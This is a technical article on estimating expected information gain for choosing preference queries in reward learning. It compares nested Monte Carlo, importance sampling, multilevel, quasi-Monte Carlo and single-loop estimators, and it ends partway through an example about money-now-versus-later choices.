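# Estimating expected information gain for preference queries when the reward posterior is intractable

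## Preference queries, expected information gain and the two obstacles to computing it

Preference learning estimates what a person wants from the choices they make. A system shows someone two options, such as two robot trajectories or two draft replies, and asks which is better, a question called a preference query. It uses the answers to fit the parameters of a reward model, a function that should give higher scores to options the person likes more. Answering takes people time, so it is better to choose the questions than to draw them at random. A common rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG), the amount by which the answer should, on average, reduce uncertainty about the parameters. EIG is an average over a probability distribution called the reward posterior, which almost never has a formula, so working systems estimate EIG instead of computing it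 exactly.

### Comparisons and the reward posterior

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table, past a laptop and a person. They describe each trajectory by a few features: distance to the laptop, distance to the person, height above the table, how upright the cup stays, and some features of irrelevant objects such as an apple. The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of these features, and the robot does not know the weights. It can show the person two trajectories and ask which is better. The simulation has a bank of 50,000 trajectories, so if the person will answer only twenty questions, the robot can ask about only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

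Developers of language models face the same problem. Their options are responses to a prompt, and their reward model is often a pretrained language model whose final layer is replaced by a single scoring output, as Liu, Shi and Sun describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

To learn from a choice, the system needs an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r_\theta(A)$ for the reward of option $A$ under parameters $\theta$. Then

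$$P(A \succ B \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(A)}}{e^{r_\theta(A)} + e^{r_\theta(B)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(A) - r_\theta(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and in 1959 Luce derived a version for any number of options from an axiom about choice. The main alternative to Bradley-Terry, the Thurstone-Mosteller or probit model, uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one. The two models usually fit data about equally well, though some of the integrals that come up later are easier with the probit.

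The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so no number of comparisons can reveal that constant. With a linear reward, the model reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two options' features.

The learner starts from a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ and updates it by Bayes' rule. After answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to queries $q_1, \dots, q_n$, which together make up the data $D$, the reward posterior is

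$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid q_i, \theta).$$

Each answer multiplies the distribution by a logistic curve, which lowers the probability of parameters that made the answer unlikely.

### Expected information gain in two forms

Expected information gain dates to 1956, when Lindley proposed measuring the information in an experiment using Shannon's information theory and a prior over the parameters. The measure suited experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes the underlying analogy, in which the unknown parameter is a signal and the data are the output of a noisy channel. When the data are answers to preference queries, the channel is the person answering.

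Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum p \log p$, or the corresponding integral for continuous parameters. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The EIG of a query $q$ is the expected fall in the entropy of the parameters:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(\theta \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid y, q, D)\big].$$

The average runs over the answers the person might give, each with its current predicted probability. An equivalent form works with the entropy of the answer:

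$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(y \mid q, D) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid q, \theta)\big].$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the learner. The second measures how unpredictable it would remain to someone who knew the true parameters. The equality takes two lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{EIG}(q) &= \mathbb{E}_{\theta, y}\big[\log p(\theta \mid y, q, D) - \log p(\theta \mid D)\big] \\
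&= \mathbb{E}_{\theta, y}\big[\log p(y \mid \theta, q) - \log p(y \mid q, D)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the expected fall in parameter entropy, written as a single average. By Bayes' rule, $p(\theta \mid y, q, D)/p(\theta \mid D)$ equals $p(y \mid \theta, q)/p(y \mid q, D)$. Substituting this gives the bottom line, which is the entropy of the answer minus its expected entropy when the parameters are known. Both lines equal the mutual information between the parameters and the answer.

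A small example shows that the two forms agree. The robot puts 90% on the hypothesis that the person mostly cares about the cup's distance from people, and 10% on the hypothesis that the laptop matters most. For some query, the probability of answer $A$ is 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second, so the robot expects $A$ with probability 0.82. The entropy of that prediction is 0.68 bits and the entropy under either hypothesis alone is 0.47 bits, so the EIG is 0.21 bits. The same value comes from the entropy of the parameters, which starts at 0.47 bits. Answer $A$ reduces it to about 0.10 bits, while answer $B$ makes the hypotheses equally likely and raises it to 1 bit. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.26 bits, a fall of 0.21. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that a single observation can increase uncertainty, as answer $B$ does here, although the average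 information gain over observations can never be negative.

Paninski, who used mutual information as the objective for choosing stimuli and other queries, described a literature on the measure scattered across statistics, computer vision and machine learning. In an early landmark paper, *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), MacKay warned that such criteria assume the hypothesis space is correct, and that this may be their main weakness. For example, if the person cares about motor noise but none of the coffee robot's features records it, a query can have a high EIG and still teach the robot nothing about that preference.

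Machine learning researchers call the answer-entropy form BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. The name comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, who favoured this form for practical reasons. The parameter-entropy form requires a fresh posterior for every candidate query and every possible answer, so 1,000 candidate pairs mean 2,000 posterior updates before the learner has asked anything. It also requires the entropy of a distribution that may have hundreds of dimensions. The BALD form reuses the current posterior for all candidates, and the only entropies in it are those of a yes-or-no variable. With $h(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ for the entropy of such a variable, and $p_\theta$ for the probability that a person with parameters $\theta$ prefers $A$, it reads

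$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = h\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[h(p_\theta)\big].$$

*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) scores candidate pairs with this difference of binary entropies. Its system fits vibration feedback to a user's taste within a fixed number of comparisons.

### Uncertain answers that carry no information

If we drop the subtracted term and ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict, we can choose a poor preference query. To show how, we return to the coffee robot and compare four queries, with the two hypotheses, people first or laptop first, now equally probable.

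| The two trajectories | Chance of $A$ if people matter | Chance of $A$ if the laptop matters | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Expected entropy given the parameters (bits) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on both distances | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| $A$ avoids the person, $B$ avoids the laptop | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| $A$ avoids the person better, equal on the laptop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
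| $A$ is better on both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The robot cannot predict the answer to either of the top two queries. In the first row, the person would choose at random whatever their values, so the answer would give no information about those values. In the second row, each hypothesis makes a confident prediction, but the predictions conflict.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) found this fault in volume removal, a criterion then popular in robotics. Volume removal chooses the query that maximises the expected value of $1 - P(y \mid q, \theta)$, and so favours queries whose answers should eliminate many hypotheses. The paper proves that a query with $K$ identical trajectories attains the largest possible value, $1 - 1/K$, so showing the same trajectory twice is optimal by this criterion. The method had worked in practice only because its optimisers tended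 to stop at other, local solutions. Even when the options did differ, they could be too similar for a person to choose between. For example, a robot that halves its range of plausible speeds ends up asking whether a person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. EIG gives the identical pair a score of zero, the lowest possible.

Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, show that choosing the experiment with the most unpredictable outcome also maximizes EIG when the measurement noise is the same for every experiment and every parameter value, because the subtracted term is then constant. Bradley-Terry noise, however, is largest when the options are equally good and shrinks as the reward gap grows.

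The BALD form also shows that EIG cannot exceed the entropy of the answer, because the conditional entropy it subtracts is never negative for a discrete answer. The limit is therefore 1 bit, or 0.693 nats, for two options and $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ options. A two-way query reaches the full bit only if the learner considers both answers equally likely and every plausible reward function predicts its answer with certainty. Under Bradley-Terry, finite rewards never make an answer certain, so twenty comparisons give the coffee robot fewer than 20 bits in expectation. Identifying one reward function among 1,024 equally probable ones takes 10 bits, which requires at least ten comparisons even if the person never errs. The limit can also be used to check software, since an estimate above 1 bit for a two-way comparison is wrong.

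### Two separate obstacles

The calculations so far involved only two hypotheses and were simple enough to do on a calculator. With continuous reward weights, there are two obstacles to computing EIG, which is why *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) calls it "doubly-intractable" outside special cases.

One obstacle is that the posterior after a comparison is a Gaussian density times a logistic curve, which is not Gaussian or in any other standard family. Each further answer multiplies in another logistic curve. If the person instead gave each trajectory a numerical score with Gaussian noise, and the reward were linear with a Gaussian prior, the posterior would also be Gaussian. EIG would then be exactly half the difference between the log-determinants of the covariance before and after the answer. For comparisons, Stanford's *Action*, a textbook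 chapter on decisions under uncertain preferences, uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak.

The problem is less severe for a linear reward. The logarithms of the Gaussian prior and of each logistic factor are concave, so the posterior has a single peak, though it may be lopsided. A neural reward model's posterior may have several peaks, because its rewards depend nonlinearly on the parameters and different weights can explain the same answers about equally well. Even a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen language model has thousands of weights. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 8,192 for the 70-billion one.

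The other obstacle is the marginal answer probability, the chance of an answer averaged over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid q, D) = \int p(y \mid \theta, q)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

This integral rarely has a closed form either, and the EIG contains its logarithm. A plain average is easy to estimate from samples because overestimates and underestimates cancel over many repetitions. After taking the logarithm, they no longer cancel exactly, which leaves a bias. The parameter-entropy form does not avoid the problem, because $p(y \mid q, D)$ is also the normalising constant of the posterior after answer $y$. Huan and colleagues observe that the parameter-entropy form requires the normalised posterior for every possible answer, while the other form requires its normalising constant.

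How hard the marginal is to estimate depends on the kind of answer. If the person picks one of two trajectories, a program can list both answers and estimate both probabilities from the same samples. If the person types a sentence or moves a slider, there are too many answers to list, and each simulated answer needs its own estimate.

The two obstacles need different remedies. Even perfect samples from the posterior give only an estimate of the marginal, but its error shrinks as the number of samples grows. A badly fitted Gaussian approximation to the posterior gives the wrong information gain even when the integral over it is exact, because the Gaussian represents different beliefs from the learner's, and more computing will not correct that error.

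A working system must therefore overcome both obstacles. Merker and colleagues represent the posterior with a set of sampled weight vectors, then sum over the two possible choices. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* combines a Laplace approximation with an average over a single Gaussian variable, the reward difference between the two vibrations.

| Method | Obstacle | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) and particle methods | Posterior | Draw reward weights from a distribution known only up to a constant |
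| Laplace and other Gaussian approximations | Posterior, and partly the marginal | Put a Gaussian in place of the posterior, which for linear rewards leaves a one-dimensional integral |
| Ensembles | Posterior of a neural reward model | Treat several separately trained models as if they were posterior samples |
| Single-loop estimator | Marginal, when answers are few | Sum over every answer and share one set of posterior samples |
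| Nested Monte Carlo | Marginal, when answers are many | Compute a separate inner average for each simulated answer |
| Variational bounds | Marginal | Fit an approximate distribution that yields a guaranteed lower or upper limit on the EIG |

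## Nested Monte Carlo and the source of its bias

Nested Monte Carlo (NMC) estimates EIG by simulating answers and then estimating the marginal probability of each one from a separate set of inner samples. It works for any answer that a program can simulate and assign a probability to, including slider positions and long rankings. Researchers use it as the baseline for faster methods. Its estimates are too high on average. More inner samples shrink this bias but make NMC much slower than an ordinary average. When a query has only a few possible answers, an estimator that sums over them instead of simulating them needs less computation.

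### The double loop

Suppose the coffee robot shows two trajectories and the person replies with a slider, which runs from 0 (the first is far better) to 100 (the second is far better). For a query $q$, NMC has five steps:

1. Draw $N$ parameter vectors $\theta_{1,0}, \dots, \theta_{N,0}$ from the reward posterior.
2. From each one, simulate an answer $y_n$.
3. For each simulated answer, draw $M$ fresh parameter vectors $\theta_{n,1}, \dots, \theta_{n,M}$ and average the probabilities they give to $y_n$. This inner average estimates the marginal answer probability.
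4. Divide the probability of $y_n$ under the parameters that produced it by the inner average, and take the logarithm.
5. Average the $N$ logarithms.

With $\hat p(y_n)$ for the inner average, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(y_n \mid \theta_{n,0}, q)}{\hat p(y_n)}, \qquad \hat p(y_n) = \frac{p(y_n \mid \theta_{n,1}, q) + \dots + p(y_n \mid \theta_{n,M}, q)}{M}.$$

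Ryan published this estimator in 2003 for experimental design, where the parameters come from a prior. A learner that has already asked some questions draws the parameters from its current posterior instead. Many authors call the method double-loop Monte Carlo. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2018) note in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* that Myung and colleagues used it implicitly in 2013.

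Each query requires $N(M+1)$ evaluations of an answer's probability. With 1,000 samples in each loop, that is about a million evaluations, and a search over 1,000 candidate queries takes about a billion. Huan and Marzouk proposed using the same parameter samples in both loops. With a neural reward model, the slow step is scoring the two trajectories under each parameter vector. Reusing samples lets a program score the pair $N$ times and store the results, instead of scoring it about $NM$ times. Beck, Dia and colleagues (2017) warn in *Fast Bayesian experimental design* that reusing samples generally adds another bias.

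### Why the estimate is too high

The inner average is an unbiased estimate of the true marginal probability, but taking its logarithm introduces bias. Suppose the true marginal probability of an answer is 0.5, and the inner average comes out as 0.25 half the time and 0.75 the other half. These values average to 0.5, but their negative logarithms, 1.39 and 0.29, average to 0.84, while the correct value is 0.69. An underestimate of the probability raises the EIG estimate more than an equal overestimate lowers it.

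This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The negative logarithm is convex, so NMC overestimates the EIG on average for any finite $M$. Rainforth and colleagues prove the same for every strictly convex function and every unbiased inner estimate with nonzero variance, so better sampling in the inner loop reduces the bias but does not remove it.

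To find the size of the bias, write the inner average as $\hat p = p\,(1+\delta)$, where $p$ is the true marginal probability and $\delta$ is the relative error, with mean zero. For small $\delta$,

$$-\log \hat p = -\log p - \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 - \cdots$$

The term in $\delta$ averages to zero, and the term in $\delta^2$ does not. Its average is half the variance of $\delta$, which is proportional to $1/M$ because $\hat p$ is a mean of $M$ independent samples. Beck and colleagues give the bias and variance of the whole estimator as

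$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{1}{2M}\,\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_\theta\!\left(\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{p(y)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{C_1}{N} + \frac{C_2}{NM}.$$

Here $C_1$ is the variance of the exact log ratio $\log\,[p(y\mid\theta)/p(y)]$, and $C_2$ is another constant. The bias therefore depends on the inner loop and the variance mainly on the outer one. Ryan had already derived the $1/M$ order for the bias and the $1/N$ order for the variance under some approximations.

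A little algebra turns the bias into a more telling form:

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{1}{2M}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}\!\left[\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{p(y)}\right] - 1\right) \;\ge\; \frac{e^{\mathrm{EIG}} - 1}{2M}.$$

Jensen's inequality applies again, this time to an average over parameters and the answers they produce. It implies that the leading term of the bias grows at least exponentially with the query's EIG, measured in nats.

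For a choice between two options, the expected ratio cannot exceed 2, so the leading bias is at most $1/(2M)$ nats. The query in which one trajectory avoids the person and the other avoids the laptop has an EIG of 0.71 bits and a bias of about $0.58/M$ bits. The query worth 0.21 bits has a bias of about $0.18/M$ bits. With 100 inner samples, NMC overestimates both EIGs by just under 1%. Noise is the larger problem here. The log ratio of the first query has a standard deviation of 0.64 nats, so even with 1,000 simulated answers the standard error is 0.02 nats, or 0.03 bits.

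The slider needs more inner samples. Suppose the person's position on it varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the learner considers every underlying position from 0 to 100 equally likely. The EIG is then about 3.2 nats, and the leading bias is about $14/M$. With 100 inner samples, the estimate is too high by roughly 0.14 nats. Reducing the bias to about 0.01 nats takes more than 1,000 inner samples.

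To choose a query, a learner needs to rank the candidates correctly more than it needs accurate EIG values, so a bias shared by all candidates would do no harm. Coons and Huan (2025), in *A Multi-fidelity Estimator of the Expected Information Gain*, report Ryan's suggestion that the bias may be roughly constant across designs. The lower bound above shows that the bias cannot be roughly constant in general. For the two comparisons, it is close to proportional to the EIG, which also preserves the ranking. But if the robot can ask for either a comparison or a slider position, using the same small $M$ overestimates the slider's EIG by far more than the comparison's.

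### How fast the error falls

Rainforth and colleagues prove that, when the outer function is smooth, the mean squared error of NMC falls as

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{M^2}\right).$$

The first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. If the function is only Lipschitz (its slope is bounded), the guarantee weakens to $O(1/N + 1/M)$.

The total number of samples is $T = NM$. If $N$ is proportional to $M^2$, the two parts of the smooth bound shrink at the same rate, and $T$ is proportional to $M^3$. The mean squared error then falls as $T^{-2/3}$, so the root mean squared error falls as $T^{-1/3}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for an ordinary Monte Carlo average. To make the root mean squared error ten times smaller, NMC needs 100 times as many outer samples and ten times as many inner samples per outer sample, which is 1,000 times as many in total, compared with 100 times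 as many for an ordinary average.

These theorems do not quite cover the logarithm, because its slope is unbounded near zero. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (Goda, Hironaka and Iwamoto, 2019) treats the logarithm directly and shows that the same amount of computation suffices if the ratio $p(y\mid\theta)/p(y)$ and its logarithm do not take extreme values too often.

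Rainforth and colleagues checked the rates on a problem with a known answer. They drew $y$ uniformly between −1 and 1, and estimated the average logarithm of its marginal density under a model with a standard normal parameter and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. The exact value is $\tfrac12\log\frac{2}{5\pi} - \frac{2}{15}$, about −1.16. Over 1,000 runs per setting, the error fell at the predicted rate both for $N$ proportional to $M$ and for $N$ proportional to $M^2$. With $M$ held fixed, the estimates converged quickly, but to a wrong value. This failure is easy to miss in practice because the spread between repeated runs shrinks as $N$ grows, which makes the results look more reliable.

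The best split also depended on the budget, and at small budgets it used a larger share of inner samples than the asymptotic formula gives. With $N = T^{a}$ outer samples and a total budget of $T$, theory gives $a = 2/3$ in the limit, but the best value in the experiment was about 0.5 for a thousand samples and about 0.6 for ten million. For a thousand samples, $a = 0.5$ gives about 32 in each loop, while $a = 2/3$ gives 100 outer and 10 inner samples.

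The slow rate comes from the logarithm rather than from having two loops. Rainforth and colleagues point out that a linear function of the inner average causes no bias, and that a square can also avoid it, because the square of an expectation equals the expected product of two independent copies. In *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound*, Tsilifis, Ghanem and Hajali (2015) replace the entropy of the answer with a lower bound, $-\log \int p(y)^2\,dy$. They search for the design that minimises the integral of the squared density, which a plain double average estimates without bias. Their derivation assumes the same Gaussian noise for every design and parameter value. Slider responses might satisfy this assumption, but Bradley-Terry choices do not. The design with the highest bound also need not have the highest EIG.

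### When few inner samples explain the answer

The expansion in $\delta$ assumes the inner average is close to its true value. It fails when the simulated answer is likely only in a small region of parameter space and few or none of the $M$ samples fall in that region.

In the slider example with ten inner samples, an answer away from the ends of the scale has a 35% chance of having no inner sample within 5 points of it. If the nearest sample is exactly 5 points away and the rest are much further, the inner average is about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The true marginal density is 0.01, so the information gain computed from this one simulated answer is 11 nats too high, which is more than three times the EIG of the query.

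In worse cases every inner probability is too small for the computer to represent, so the program rounds the average to zero and fails when it takes the logarithm. Beck and colleagues call this arithmetic underflow and attribute it to small measurement noise and to large data sets, since the probability of the data falls exponentially with the number of measurements. Underflow is rare for a single choice between two options but could occur for a batch of 20 comparisons, because the batch has about a million possible answer patterns and the probability of each is a product of 20 factors.

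Their remedy is importance sampling, which draws the inner samples from the region that matters and corrects for doing so. For each simulated answer $y_n$, the program searches for the parameters $\hat\theta_n$ that would be most probable after that answer. It then builds a Laplace approximation $g_n$ there, taking the covariance from the curvature. It draws the inner samples from $g_n$ and weights each one:

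$$\hat p(y_n) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(y_n \mid \tilde\theta_{n,m}, q)\; p(\tilde\theta_{n,m} \mid D)}{g_n(\tilde\theta_{n,m})}, \qquad \tilde\theta_{n,m} \sim g_n.$$

The weights keep the inner average unbiased even if the posterior is not Gaussian. A Gaussian that fits the posterior poorly makes the average noisier, but the average's error still disappears as $M$ grows.

Beck and colleagues tested the method on a nonlinear model with one unknown parameter. To reach an error of 0.001, they needed 5 inner samples instead of 100,000. The search for $\hat\theta_n$ took about 30 extra runs of the model for each simulated answer, so total computation fell by a smaller factor than the number of inner samples did. At an error of 0.01, the new method was about 100 times faster than plain NMC. They also considered centring the Gaussian on the parameters that generated the answer, which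 would need no search, but these were often too far from the peak.

The computation needed to reach an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ still grows as $\varepsilon^{-3}$ in the limit $\varepsilon \to 0$, but with a much smaller constant. Over the tolerances that were timed, it grew only as $\varepsilon^{-2}$, because the same small number of inner samples was enough for all of them.

In preference learning, the formula contains the density of the current reward posterior, which a learner usually knows only up to a constant. Leaving out the constant shifts every query's estimate by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same but the values no longer measure information gain in bits or nats. If a neural reward model's posterior has several peaks, a Gaussian proposal around one of them can miss the others, which usually makes the inner average too small. A neural network can instead learn proposals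 from simulated answers.

### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Importance sampling makes each inner sample more useful. Multilevel Monte Carlo instead reduces the number of expensive inner averages. Let $P_\ell$ be the log ratio for one simulated answer, computed with $M_\ell = 2^\ell M_0$ inner samples, so that each level has twice as many as the one before. The expected value at the highest level $L$ is a sum of differences:

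$$\mathbb{E}[P_L] = \mathbb{E}[P_0] + \mathbb{E}[P_1 - P_0] + \dots + \mathbb{E}[P_L - P_{L-1}].$$

The program estimates each term separately. The first term is noisy but takes little computation, so the program can use many simulated answers to estimate it. The later terms take a lot of computation, but if $P_\ell$ and $P_{\ell-1}$ share their random samples, the difference between them is small and a few simulated answers are enough.

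Goda and colleagues make the differences smaller still with an antithetic estimator. They split the inner samples at level $\ell$ into two halves, with averages $\hat p_a$ and $\hat p_b$, and use

$$Z_\ell = \tfrac12\big(\log \hat p_a + \log \hat p_b\big) - \log\big(\tfrac12(\hat p_a + \hat p_b)\big)$$

as the correction. Errors of first order cancel because the full average is exactly the mean of the two halves. What remains is proportional to the squared gap between the halves, so doubling the number of inner samples cuts the variance of the correction by about four while only doubling its cost. Most of the work then falls on the cheap levels, and the total cost drops from $\varepsilon^{-3}$ to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, the same rate as for an ordinary average. The proof again requires that extreme values of the ratio and its logarithm are rare.

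In the experiments, both the multilevel method and the NMC baseline used Laplace-based importance sampling. For a linear model with an exact EIG of 4.4574 nats, the multilevel method reduced computation by a factor of more than 380 at a tolerance of 0.0005. With ten repeated measurements, the factor was more than 50. A more realistic test compared three schedules for taking 15 blood samples after a drug dose. The estimated EIGs were 10.74, 10.63 and 10.21 nats, and the multilevel method reduced computation by a factor of about 30 for each.

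Those reductions in computation apply to a very strict tolerance. The two best schedules differed by 0.11 nats, so an error of 0.01 would have been small enough to rank them. Since the advantage of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ over $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, a tolerance 20 times looser would eliminate most of a 30-fold reduction. Multilevel sampling therefore saves less computation than the headline figures when a learner only needs to pick a good question.

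### Cheaper models and more even samples

Coons and Huan reduce the variance by combining an accurate model with faster approximations of it. They run all the models on a small shared set of samples, then run only the approximations on a much larger set. The difference between the approximations' average outputs on the two sets indicates how unrepresentative the small set was, and they use it to correct the accurate model's estimate. The weight on the correction depends on how closely the models' outputs correlate, which they measure in a pilot run.

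They tested this on a one-parameter benchmark with two approximate models, whose compute requirements they set at a tenth and a hundredth of the accurate model's. All methods had the same compute budget, enough for 1,000 outer and 2,500 inner samples with plain NMC. The new estimator had 7 to 9 times less variance, and 17 to 23 times less when the models shared their inner samples. In a second application, they chose where to place a pressure probe in a turbulent flow, using flow solvers that took between 2 seconds and half an hour per run.

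The estimator has the same expected value, and therefore the same inner-loop bias, as NMC with the same number of inner samples for the accurate model, so Coons and Huan advise keeping that number reasonably large. Their derivation also assumes that the answer is a smooth, invertible function of random noise, which can hold for a slider position but not for a choice between two trajectories.

Quasi-Monte Carlo methods replace random samples with points that cover the space more evenly, such as the Sobol' sequence. For smooth functions, the error of an average then falls roughly as $1/N$ or faster, instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$. *Median randomized quasi-Monte Carlo for nested integration* (Bartuska, Liu and Tempone, 2026) reviews the progress made with these methods. *Double-loop randomized quasi-Monte Carlo estimator for nested integration* (2023) used such points in both loops and reduced the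 required computation to almost $\varepsilon^{-10/9}$. *Multilevel randomized quasi-Monte Carlo estimator for nested integration* (2024) added levels and reduced it to almost $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$.

| Method | Cost for error $\varepsilon$ | Growth in cost for ten times less error |
|---|---|---|
| NMC | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 times |
| NMC with Laplace-based importance sampling | $\varepsilon^{-3}$, with a smaller constant | 1,000 times |
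| Multilevel Monte Carlo | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 times |
| Double-loop randomized quasi-Monte Carlo | almost $\varepsilon^{-10/9}$ | about 13 times |
| Multilevel randomized quasi-Monte Carlo | almost $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$ | about 8 times |

Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo shuffles the points several times and averages the results, but rare shuffles with very large errors dominate the overall error. The 2026 method of Bartuska and colleagues takes the median instead, in both loops. For very smooth functions, they prove that the error then falls faster than any fixed power of the number of points. This result does not apply directly to EIG, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability of an answer approaches zero. They use importance sampling to remove that singularity, which preserves the fast rate for the inner loop and guarantees a slower but still good rate for the outer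 loop.

The gains fade as the number of parameters grows. In their EIG example, the median clearly improved the inner loop with one or two parameters, but with four its error was only slightly smaller than that of the mean. They measured the two loops separately because showing the limiting behaviour of the full estimator would have taken too many samples. The theory for EIG assumes a uniform prior, and they leave Gaussian priors to later work.

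Reward learning fits these conditions poorly. The coffee robot has more than four features, and a scoring layer on a language model has thousands of weights. Evenly spaced points also require a formula that maps a unit cube onto the distribution of the parameters. A learner has such a formula for a simple prior, but after a few answers it usually has only MCMC samples.

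## A single-loop estimator when the possible answers are few

A comparison has two possible answers, or three if the person may call the options equal. A program can go through all of them instead of simulating answers as nested Monte Carlo (NMC) does. It draws one set of parameter samples from the reward posterior and uses the whole set to estimate both entropies in the BALD form of the EIG. This single-loop estimator takes far less computation than NMC. Like NMC, it is biased, but its bias is downward, and for comparisons the bias matters less than the sampling noise.

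### One set of samples for both entropies

Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ be samples from the reward posterior. For each possible answer $y$, the program averages the probabilities that the samples give to $y$, which estimates the marginal answer probability. It then takes the entropy of those averages and subtracts the average of the entropies:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(q) = -\sum_{y} \hat p(y)\log \hat p(y) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{y} p(y\mid\theta_m,q)\log p(y\mid\theta_m,q), \qquad \hat p(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y\mid\theta_m,q).$$

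Rainforth and colleagues derived this estimator in 2018 for experiments with a finite set of outcomes. In robotics, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use the same quantity with the terms collected under one logarithm:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{y} p(y\mid\theta_m,q)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid\theta_m,q)}{\hat p(y)}.$$

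*Bayesian Active Learning for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) interprets this version as comparing each sampled model's prediction with the consensus of all of them. A query scores high when the individual predictions differ from the consensus, and exactly zero when they are all the same, however few samples there are.

For a comparison, the probability of $B$ is one minus the probability of $A$, so each query takes $M$ evaluations. With 1,000 samples and 1,000 candidate queries, this comes to a million evaluations, while NMC with 1,000 samples in each loop needs about a billion. If the reward model is slow, the program can score every trajectory once under each sample and store the scores. Computing the EIG of any pair then takes only subtractions, logistic functions and logarithms.

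Suppose half of the coffee robot's posterior lies on parameters that give answer $A$ a probability of 0.9, and the other half on parameters that give it 0.1. The marginal probability of $A$ is 0.5, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Given the parameters, the entropy is 0.469 bits in both halves. The EIG is the difference, 0.531 bits. If every sample gave $A$ a probability of 0.5, the answer would be just as hard to predict, but the EIG would be zero.

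A third answer adds one term to each sum. Bıyık and colleagues let the person reply "About Equal", and model that reply with a parameter $\delta$ for the smallest difference the person can perceive:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta + r(B) - r(A)}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B),$$

where $P(B)$ has the same form as $P(A)$ with the rewards exchanged. With $\delta = 1$, the value in their experiments, two equally good options draw "About Equal" 46% of the time. A reward gap of 3 gives 88% for the better option, 10% for "About Equal" and 2% for the worse one. The limit on the EIG rises from 1 bit to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits.

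The extra reply, "About Equal", is useful evidence because it indicates that the two rewards are close. In simulations with 100 random reward functions, Bıyık and colleagues compared a learner that used these replies with one that discarded them. Using them sped up learning in a driving task, a tossing task and a robot-arm task, but made little difference in a simple linear system.

### Convergence, and a test on choices about money

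The mean squared error of the single-loop estimator falls as $O(1/M)$, the rate of an ordinary Monte Carlo average, which NMC does not reach.

In their proof, Rainforth and colleagues treat $x \log x$ as having bounded slope between 0 and 1, but the slope is unbounded near zero. The rate still holds for comparisons, because finite rewards give every answer a positive probability under Bradley-Terry, and the slope is bounded near any positive value.

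They tested the estimator on a preference query from psychology: "Would you prefer £A now, or £B in D days?" The model has one parameter for how steeply a person discounts the future and another for how variable their choices are, and it gives each answer a probability of at least 1%. They fixed B at 100 and D at 50. At the centre of their prior, the delayed £100 is worth about £64 today.

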